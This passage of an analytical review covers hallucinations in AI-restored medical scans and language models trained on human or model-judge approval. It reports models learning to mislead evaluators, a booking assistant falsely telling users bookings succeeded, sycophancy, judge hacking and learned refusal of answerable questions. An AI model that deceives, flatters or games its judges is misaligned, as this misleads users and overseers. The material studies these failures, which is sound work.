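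No perfectly realistic estimate can beat Y/√2 in this example. This follows from a formula derived in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) and restated in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026). If we measure the lack of realism P by the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest possible squared error is

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the error of the most accurate estimate, and P* is that estimate's lack of realism. For normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so P* = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29. Perfect realism (P = 0) then requires an error of 0.5 + 0.29² ≈ 0.59, which is 17% higher than D*. This is well below the maximum increase of 100%.

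### Twice the inherent uncertainty

A later theorem appears to contradict this low price. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove that perfect realism requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty of the problem. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which describes how spread out a quantity is and equals the variance for a normal distribution. The inherent uncertainty, N(X|Y), is the spread of possible true images that remains once the scan Y is known. The theorem states that

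N(X̂ − X | Y) ≥ η(P) × N(X|Y)

where η is 2 at perfect realism and falls toward 1 as the demand for realism weakens.

The theorem uses a stricter definition of realism, under which the outputs for each scan must vary in the same way as the true images that could have produced it. A method that meets this standard has to choose at random among the possible images, which adds to the existing uncertainty about the truth. In the worked example, the inherent uncertainty has a variance of 0.5 and the posterior draw's error has a variance of 1, exactly double. The estimate Y/√2 always gives the same answer for the same reading, so it fails the stricter standard and the factor of two doesn't apply to it. Asking radiologists whether single scans look real doesn't enforce the stricter standard. How much accuracy a developer must give up therefore depends on which kind of realism the judge checks.

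Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues also tested programs that enlarge photographs or fill in missing parts. The more realistic outputs generally came with more uncertainty. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound calculated from how the errors vary. They did not count false details, which a doctor would want to know about.

### What readers find in restored scans

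Radiologists can rate restored scans as better looking even when they find less disease on them. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a CT study by Jensen and colleagues. Three radiologists gave low-dose scans reconstructed with AI an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for conventional scans at the standard dose. But of 161 cancerous liver lesions, they missed 25 on the AI scans and only 2 on the conventional ones. The quality scores did not reveal this loss, though we can't tell how much of it the AI caused, because the dose also differed.

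*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical study of brain MRI using Deep Resolve Boost, software that reconstructs images from faster scans. Quality was unchanged or better in 95.7% of the image series, yet 84.8% of the accelerated series contained new artifacts. Many artifacts don't resemble anatomy, so the second figure isn't a hallucination rate. In two patients, however, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

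High agreement on the main diagnosis can also hide a small loss of detail. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of a two-minute MRI examination with a ten-minute one. Two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases. In the other case, a tiny spot, possibly a recent stroke, was harder to see on the fast scan. Thicker image slices may have contributed, and a single case can't show how often this happens.

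The design of some reader studies prevents them from detecting hallucinations. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), two neuroradiologists rated 36 scans of newborns without knowing which 18 came from a diffusion model. In this part of the study, they scored noise, artifacts and how clearly they could see structures such as the cortex. A reader cannot know from the scan alone whether a fold that looks clear in the cortex is really there in the baby. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging*, likewise warn that realistic hallucinations may mislead even expert readers who have no reference image.

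Reader studies are also uncommon. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found that 57 used human readers. Only 18 reported both a reader assessment and an automatic accuracy score on the same data, the minimum needed to check whether the score predicts what readers see. Among 80 studies of generative methods, 31 mentioned hallucinations or unstable results, but only 9 used readers. These counts are lower bounds because they come mainly from titles and abstracts.

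### Paired references

A paired reference is a trusted image of the same patient, such as a scan made from the complete data before researchers discard part of it. It can reveal both hallucinations and omissions, but only if the images are compared over small enough regions.

The usual score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, averages squared error over the whole image and expresses it in decibels, where higher is better. Mai and colleagues calculate how little it reacts to a missing lesion:

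change in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + v(r − 1))

Here v is the lesion's share of the brain's volume, and r is how many times larger the squared error is inside the lesion than elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimeters, about 6 millimeters across, takes up roughly 0.007% of the brain. Even if the squared error there is 100 times larger than elsewhere, erasing the stroke lowers PSNR by only about 0.03 decibels, whereas doubling the squared error of the whole image lowers it by 3 decibels. A method that erased the stroke could make up the loss by removing a little noise elsewhere. Because the pattern of errors is assumed, the calculation shows that PSNR can barely change when a stroke is erased, but it doesn't show how often software erases one.

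Delfino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated lesion in a brain MRI. A conventional method and a neural network both preserved the lesion when reconstructing the image from a scan accelerated fourfold, and both lost it at eightfold acceleration. The conventional eightfold image was obviously poor, which would have warned a radiologist. The network's eightfold image looked good enough for a diagnosis, and its average error was smaller than that of the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion.

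*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more local test developed by a group at the FDA. The test divides the restored image and its reference into small patches and measures how closely each matching pair agrees at every level of detail, from coarse to fine. It flags a patch if the agreement breaks down at a coarser level than a set threshold. The group sets this threshold using patches that experts or a separate theoretical method have already identified as false. In CT images enlarged by a GAN called SRGAN, careful comparison showed that one loop of bowel appeared as two and that fat looked like air.

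The table shows the results on 188 CT images that resembled the training data.

| Method | PSNR (decibels) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 33.9 | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | 36.7 | 3.7% |
| SR-WGAN, another type of GAN | 39.9 | 4.2% |

SR-WGAN had the better PSNR, but the test flagged slightly more of its patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms might explain the increase. The high rate for simple interpolation, which mainly blurs, indicates that the test also flags lost sharpness that a radiologist would probably notice. All 188 images came from one patient, and the researchers had set the threshold using five images from that patient. The flagged patches can show an expert where to look, but their share does not reliably estimate how many deceptive errors a method makes.

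Xia and colleagues discuss a score called the hallucination index for PET and SPECT scans, which track a radioactive substance in the body. The index is computed by adding noise to the reference image until it is as noisy as the output, then measuring how much the two images' brightness distributions differ. In their PET example, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than a competing network but also more false content, and the competitor scored better on the index. They caution that nobody knows which value is clinically acceptable, and that a false spot in the liver counts the same as one in a less important place.

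Kc and colleagues tested the statistical distance behind this index on four MRI images. A network's reconstruction from a third of the data scored better (0.230) than a conventional reconstruction from nearly complete data (0.264), although the researchers' patch test flagged 21.9% of the network's patches and 1.0% of the conventional ones. The sample was small and the index's scores varied between images, but the result suggests that a single score for a whole image can hide local errors. Xia and colleagues recommend calculating the index over smaller regions for a similar reason.

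References also have limits. If the patient moves, the reference may be blurred or no longer line up with the restored image. Mai and colleagues also note that a standard processing step in one type of MRI can create false signs of tiny bleeds, so even a trusted image may be wrong. The test images must also include the relevant disease, because measuring how often a method erases strokes requires scans of patients who have had them. None of the studies in the review used a public collection designed around recent strokes or brain hemorrhages. In routine care there is usually no reference, because the purpose of a fast scan is to avoid the slow one.

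### Consistency with the raw measurements

An MRI scanner records signals that each combine information from many parts of the body, and software calculates the picture from them. Developers can reverse this calculation to find out what the scanner would have recorded if the restored image were correct, then compare the result with the actual recording. This check needs no reference image, and it would normally catch a program that returned somebody else's scan.

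Comparing a restored image with the scanner's measurements cannot reveal errors in information the scanner never recorded. Suppose two neighboring pixels have true brightnesses of 2 and 8, and the scanner measures only their sum, 10. A restored image with values of 5 and 5 passes the check, although the bright spot has disappeared. An image with values of 2 and 2 fails because its sum is 4.

Mathematicians describe this by splitting the restored image X̂ into two parts:

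X̂ = A⁺AX̂ + (I − A⁺A)X̂

A stands for the scanner's measurement process, A⁺ for the standard partial reversal of it, and I for leaving the image unchanged. The measurements determine the first part of the image. The second part lies in the null space, which means that changing it doesn't affect the measurements. In the example, the average brightness of 5 belongs to the first part, and the difference between the two pixels belongs to the second. Mai and colleagues point out that faster scans leave more of the image in the null space, so a consistency check offers less protection as software has to fill in more of the image.

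Real measurements also contain noise, so the check must tolerate small differences. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reports that imperceptibly small changes to the input could make two widely used types of network hallucinate, and concludes that ordinary noise could easily do the same. That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence, because the researchers searched for harmful changes and random noise may seldom resemble them.

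Iagaru and colleagues offer a way to bound the error in a reconstruction without knowing the true image. For a given measurement, they collect realistic images that fit it and calculate how much two of them can differ. If the largest difference is small, a realistic reconstruction that fits the measurement cannot contain a large false detail, but if it is large, the reconstruction may be badly wrong.

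The limit on the error holds only if the definition of "realistic" includes the patient's true image. Suppose neighboring pixels differ by at most 2 in every image the developer has collected. If two neighboring pixels sum to 10, each appears to be between 4 and 6, so the possible error looks small. But a rare lesion could make the true values 2 and 8.

The check also requires the raw measurements, which commercial scanners often don't export. It can't be done for conversions like FLAIR to T1, because the scanner never made the T1 measurements that the output would have to match.

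### Uncertainty maps

Many methods can produce several different reconstructions from the same scan, and an uncertainty map marks where they differ. In the one-number example, repeated draws from the posterior vary around Y/2 with a variance of 0.5, which is exactly the variance of the true value given Y. The map shows that a single realistic image is only one of several possibilities. It can be useful when the model has learned the right range of possibilities, but a radiologist cannot use it to determine which one is true.

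The map can mislead when the model has learned the wrong range of values. Suppose its training patients were unusually similar, so it learned a variance of 0.1 for X instead of 1. It would then estimate X as about 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.30, from a reading of Y = 3. If the patient's true value is 3, the estimate is off by nine standard deviations, yet the map shows low uncertainty. A model with the correct variance would estimate 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which is off by only about two standard deviations.

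Similarly, a model trained only on healthy brains may remove a tumor from every reconstruction, and because the reconstructions all match, the map shows no uncertainty at that spot. Iagaru and colleagues warn that badly calibrated maps can show hallucinations as high-confidence details, and Mai and colleagues make the same point about erased lesions. Patients whose disease was rare or absent in the training data are therefore more likely to receive a false image, and the map is less likely to show the error.

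## Language models trained on human approval

Most of the imaging studies tested a finished generator, so they could not show how a judge's miss rate changes when developers train on that judge's approval. With language models, researchers can measure this change by asking questions with known answers and having people check the same model's answers before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They were looking for what they call "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry), in which a model gets better at convincing people of wrong answers although nobody trained it to deceive.

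The paper distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, and RLHF directly raises only the training reward. The human reward will also rise if the substitute shares people's weaknesses, but the true reward may not change.

### The reading and programming experiments

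The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers without a time limit. The programming task used APPS, a collection of coding problems. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

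For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards. The task-specific reward came from a model that predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The general reward came from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

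The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, a freelancing website, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for accurate verdicts. A reader received $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and a programmer received between $1 and $9 depending on accuracy and confidence. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

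The share of correct outputs barely changed, but approval rose in all three experiments. The last column is an estimate of how many more wrong outputs per 100 the evaluators approved.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Miss rate, before → after | Extra undetected errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 11 |
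| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 8 |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14 |

The estimate holds the share of correct outputs constant. Each additional undetected error then raises both approval and the number of wrong verdicts by one, while each additional rejection of a correct output lowers approval by one and raises wrong verdicts by one. The increase in undetected errors is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and wrong verdicts. In programming, that increase accounts for the entire rise in approval. With the task-specific reading reward, evaluators also rejected about five more correct answers per 100, which is why approval rose by only six points. After that training, their verdicts were wrong more than half the time.

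Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increases don't come from a change in which questions the model failed. The sampling method implies about 100 such questions per experiment, which gives each miss rate a margin of error of about ten points either way. Even so, chance alone would be unlikely to produce increases of 18 to 24 points.

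The evaluators also don't seem to have become careless. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of readers in one reading experiment, 76% in the other, and 90% of programmers.

Another experiment used the same training method with the true reward. On a sample of 160 questions per task, correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate increased much less than before. The training reward therefore explains more of the problem than reinforcement learning itself. The trained reading model's arguments were often unconvincing because its reward did not depend on them, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

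### How the errors changed

In the reading task, both versions of the model sometimes invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was often irrelevant, and some arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their logical mistakes were subtler. Evaluators also approved more wrong answers with full confidence, so discarding the verdicts they were unsure of would not have solved the problem.

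In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were more likely than the original model's to pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test, so the worse program looked better. This outcome follows closely from the training reward, which depended only on passing two easy tests.

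The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on their tests, where the programs did well. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, which is the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues predict.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs without human judges, by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. Such probes work almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a certain trigger. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works on planted misbehavior may miss errors that arise in ordinary training, much as a human judge's catch rate on planted errors can be misleading.

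### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from flaws in the experiment. They had wanted to build on the work, and they reproduced its reading result with the general reward, with reward rising during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers, which led them to examine the code.

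Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so it could not check the argument against the story. The language model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether these excerpts contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that in about 88% of cases they did not. Without that information, a model can mostly only guess, and it earns more reward by defending its guess well.

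Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the original could not process texts that long. They also changed the prompts, for instance by asking the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but restored the truncation, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, rather than falling as it had in their reproduction of the original experiment.

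The comparison between the full and truncated stories is the most informative part of the critique, because the newer model and the prompts stayed the same. It shows that the missing text made a large difference to accuracy. But the researchers restored the text to the language model and the reward model together, so the comparison doesn't show which omission mattered more. Either could have kept accuracy near chance, since the language model can't find the answer without the story and the reward model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one without it.

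The critique provides less evidence on whether people would still have been misled, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They looked for cases in which reward rises while accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues' central finding was a higher miss rate with almost unchanged accuracy. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% could still have learned to argue more convincingly for its wrong answers, and only human evaluators could have settled that. The gain in accuracy with the full story makes the original result look much less typical, but it doesn't rule out an increase in the miss rate on the remaining errors.

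Chandna and colleagues examined the programming task only briefly. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense programs that people find hard to read. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence.

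In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say they intended the reward models to be flawed, to simulate flawed human supervision. Human judges with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and earlier studies had also withheld the passage from judges. They add that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they never rewarded or demonstrated deception. They accept that whether a behavior counts as intended is a matter of degree.

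The critics respond that the judges in those earlier studies had other help, such as two opposing debaters or a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. They also object that the paper does not mention the missing text. Its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers therefore could not have learned from the list what either model received.

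The reply has a point about time, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most adults about a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. Still, a person with the passage can search it for a suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. A company that trains a model to answer questions about documents would normally give the judge those documents. The reading experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when the judge lacks the information it needs, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial systems.

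Both sides accept that a judge who sees only the argument has nothing else on which to base the reward, as Blackwell's theorem implies. The jump in accuracy suggests that supplying the missing document may help a great deal, even though the improved training still relied on a reward model fitted to general human preferences.

### Feedback from users

Employers can give paid annotators instructions, references and more time to judge answers, while users who click a thumbs-up button mostly report whether they liked a reply. Chandna and colleagues draw this distinction. They doubt that the original paper provides much evidence about ordinary annotator feedback, but accept that training on user feedback has rewarded models for misleading people in real products.

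In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose software sometimes failed. It learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had not. Users were satisfied when they gave their rating because they had not yet discovered the mistake.

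The researchers also varied how many users were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% were, the model learned to recognize them and treat them differently, while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two with such users, and might see no problem in either. An average miss rate can therefore hide a group of users for whom the rate is much higher. Attempts to fix the problem, including filtering the training data with an AI judge, sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

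Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and they may reward different things. Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

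Before the release, automatic evaluations gave favorable results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to these results, even though none of the tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Users' approval was poor evidence of improvement because the new reward had trained the model to win it.

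OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account of the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the user ratings. Sycophancy is also broader than factual error, since a reply can be excessively flattering without containing a false statement. Still, the problem reached a widely used product, and a public reaction exposed it after the company's own tests had not.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

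Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) openly rewarded persuasion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. In their experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom on political issues. The researchers measured the participants' views and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

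Some of the models had received extra training for persuasion. In one version, a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked, at each turn, the candidate reply it predicted would most shift the person's views. Such training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, which gives a model more chances to make errors and the listener more to check.

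The participants reported their opinions and were not asked to find errors, so the study doesn't measure what share of errors they missed. It does directly compare how convincing and how accurate a model is when developers pursue only convincingness. Part of the accuracy loss also appeared when the researchers changed only a model's instructions, so lower accuracy in a persuasive model doesn't prove that training on approval caused it.

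### Wrong medical answers

The same caution applies to studies in which people accept false statements from a chatbot. In the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, evaluators missed 41.0% of the wrong answers even before RLHF, when the model had only learned to imitate example arguments. That figure reflects the difficulty of the task, the time limit and the plausibility of the model's writing at that stage. Only the additional 24.1 points after RLHF measure an effect of training. Recent medical studies cannot isolate this effect because they have no version of the model from before training on approval. They test how often people accept errors from a finished model, usually errors that the researchers planted or requested.

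*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts were accurate, and the other half, at the researchers' request, made false claims and supported them with plausible explanations. The doctors would have acted on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

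If we count an intention to act as acceptance, the false rejection rate is 22.5% and the miss rate is 57.5%. The reward for correctness is only 0.20, so training on these verdicts would reward convincingness more than correctness unless over 80% of the abstracts were accurate. But the sample is small, and its margin of error just includes the possibility that the doctors could not tell the two kinds of abstract apart. They also only stated an intention on paper, and might have looked up the study first with a real patient.

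The survey offers little direct support for Yesil's view that polished writing is to blame. The same model wrote all the abstracts, so the doctors never saw a false claim in clumsy prose. Grammar scores were almost the same for true and false abstracts, and for abstracts the doctors would and would not act on. The doctors were more willing to act on abstracts they considered accurate, precise and well structured. But their accuracy ratings averaged 3.15 for true abstracts and 2.88 for false ones, a difference that chance could explain.

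AI training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participating doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. The doctors scored 90% with error-free advice and 76% with flawed advice, according to Ashoo (2026) in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*.

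About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice. If the advice affected only the doctors who read it, the gap among them averaged about 20 points. No group worked without AI, so this gap may combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but not whether the course helped.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 medical students that compared misleading and correct AI explanations with no explanation. Students who received misleading explanations made less accurate diagnoses than those who received none, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

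Ashoo also describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the consequences for the patient would have been more serious. Their miss rate of about 84% was far above that of the emergency doctors, but the two figures are not directly comparable because finding a false statement within a longer text is a different task from deciding whether to act on a whole abstract.

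Patients have even less basis for judging medical answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. Others came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They gave the accurate AI answers higher ratings for validity and trustworthiness, so their approval probably had some relation to accuracy. But these ratings would give a developer who trained on them little reason to prefer a doctor's answer to an inaccurate one from the model.

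### Fluency and deference

Several of these studies suggest that fluent language hides errors, but few test this. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds. The evaluators often confused separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written but wrong answers. A score labeled "correctness" may therefore partly reflect a general impression of quality. But the study observed how people judged and did not compare more and less fluent versions of the same claims.

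*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, likewise calls it plausible that fluent text makes people defer more to a machine, but it found no studies that had tested this directly. It also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was just a category on a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, so fluency played no role. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

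When the AI system suggested the wrong category, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestion misled both groups even though it contained no argument or polished prose. Doctors may therefore accept some chatbot errors because they trust the source, not because the writing persuades them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary both the wording of the same false claim and whether doctors are told that it came from an AI system.

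## Language models trained against model judges

Laboratories often use a language model as the judge, because training can require more scores than people could give and many tasks have no answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes two recent examples. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against written criteria during training, while Kimi K3's judge writes its own criteria and ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Neither developer reports how accurate its judge's scores are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often document such practices only partly.

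### What a reference-free judge computes

A reference-free judge is given a question and a candidate answer, but no known correct answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses a typical design. The judge is given a math problem and a proposed solution, then asked whether the final answer is correct. A program compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the judge's next word to produce a score between 0 and 1. The judge may detect a mistake, but this procedure doesn't require it to solve the problem.

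Such a judge can fail because it lacks information. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a price range. On one benchmark, using a more expensive judge did not make up for missing source text. Three judges with very different prices had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on correct and wrong outputs) of 57–59% without the text and 78–80% with it.

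A math problem is different, because the question contains everything needed to check the answer. A judge that accepts a wrong answer has failed to use information it already had. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60–65% of the top three judges' mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ratings bunch near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own.

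### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when developers train on such verdicts. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. In the main experiment, the same model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the answers and judged them. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
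2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. A program pairs accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question.
4. Direct preference optimization, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions and identified its wrong answers using an answer key that was not used in the training or judging.

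Averaged over three runs, the acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers went from 21% to 20%. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. On a subset of 128 questions, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, so the rise was not simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. The accepted wrong answers were also shorter on average after training, so padding does not explain the change.

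The acceptance formula shows why this was likely. At first the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so a one-point gain in correctness raised acceptance by 0.31 points. The same gain in convincingness raised it by 0.79 points, because 79% of the answers were wrong. By the end, a one-point gain in correctness raised acceptance by just 0.06 points.

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then stayed the same, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation. But even with this perfect reward, accuracy rose by only about three points. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's usual reasoning, so the model could gain little except by becoming more convincing.

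When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, took both roles, acceptance rose in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### Errors that several judges share

Zhou then gave the answers from one Qwen3-4B run to other judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
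| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepts an answer only if all three judges do, yet after training it accepted 55% of wrong answers, hardly fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. If the judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 0.91 × 0.92 × 0.57 = 48% of the wrong answers. The panel already accepted 44% before training, so the judges shared many blind spots from the start. Training added 11 points in this run and about 21 on average over three runs, which brought the average to 65%.

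Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the panel's miss rate from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, making a wrong answer look more plausible makes it more likely to be accepted by every judge, and therefore under any voting rule in which an extra vote for acceptance never counts against an answer.

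Judges with different designs can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models," which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched it, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may arise because human raters used the scales differently from all the judges.

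But wrong answers that fool one judge do not always fool another. In Wang's experiments, those that fooled a small Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that fooled larger Qwen judges only partly fooled the Llama judge.

Judges also reject some of the same correct answers, and a model trained against them can learn to refuse that whole type of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a rejected answer earned 0. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On new questions, the model trained against this judge refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know,"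 it got 94% of the refused capitals right. Training against a majority vote of five judges had a similar effect, because the judges shared this error.

When a judge rewarded wrong answers, however, the effect was mostly limited to the questions on which the model had trained. This may be because a one-word answer gives a model little room to be more convincing, whereas a model can learn a convincing way of writing solutions and apply it to any math problem.

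### The limit of one minus accuracy

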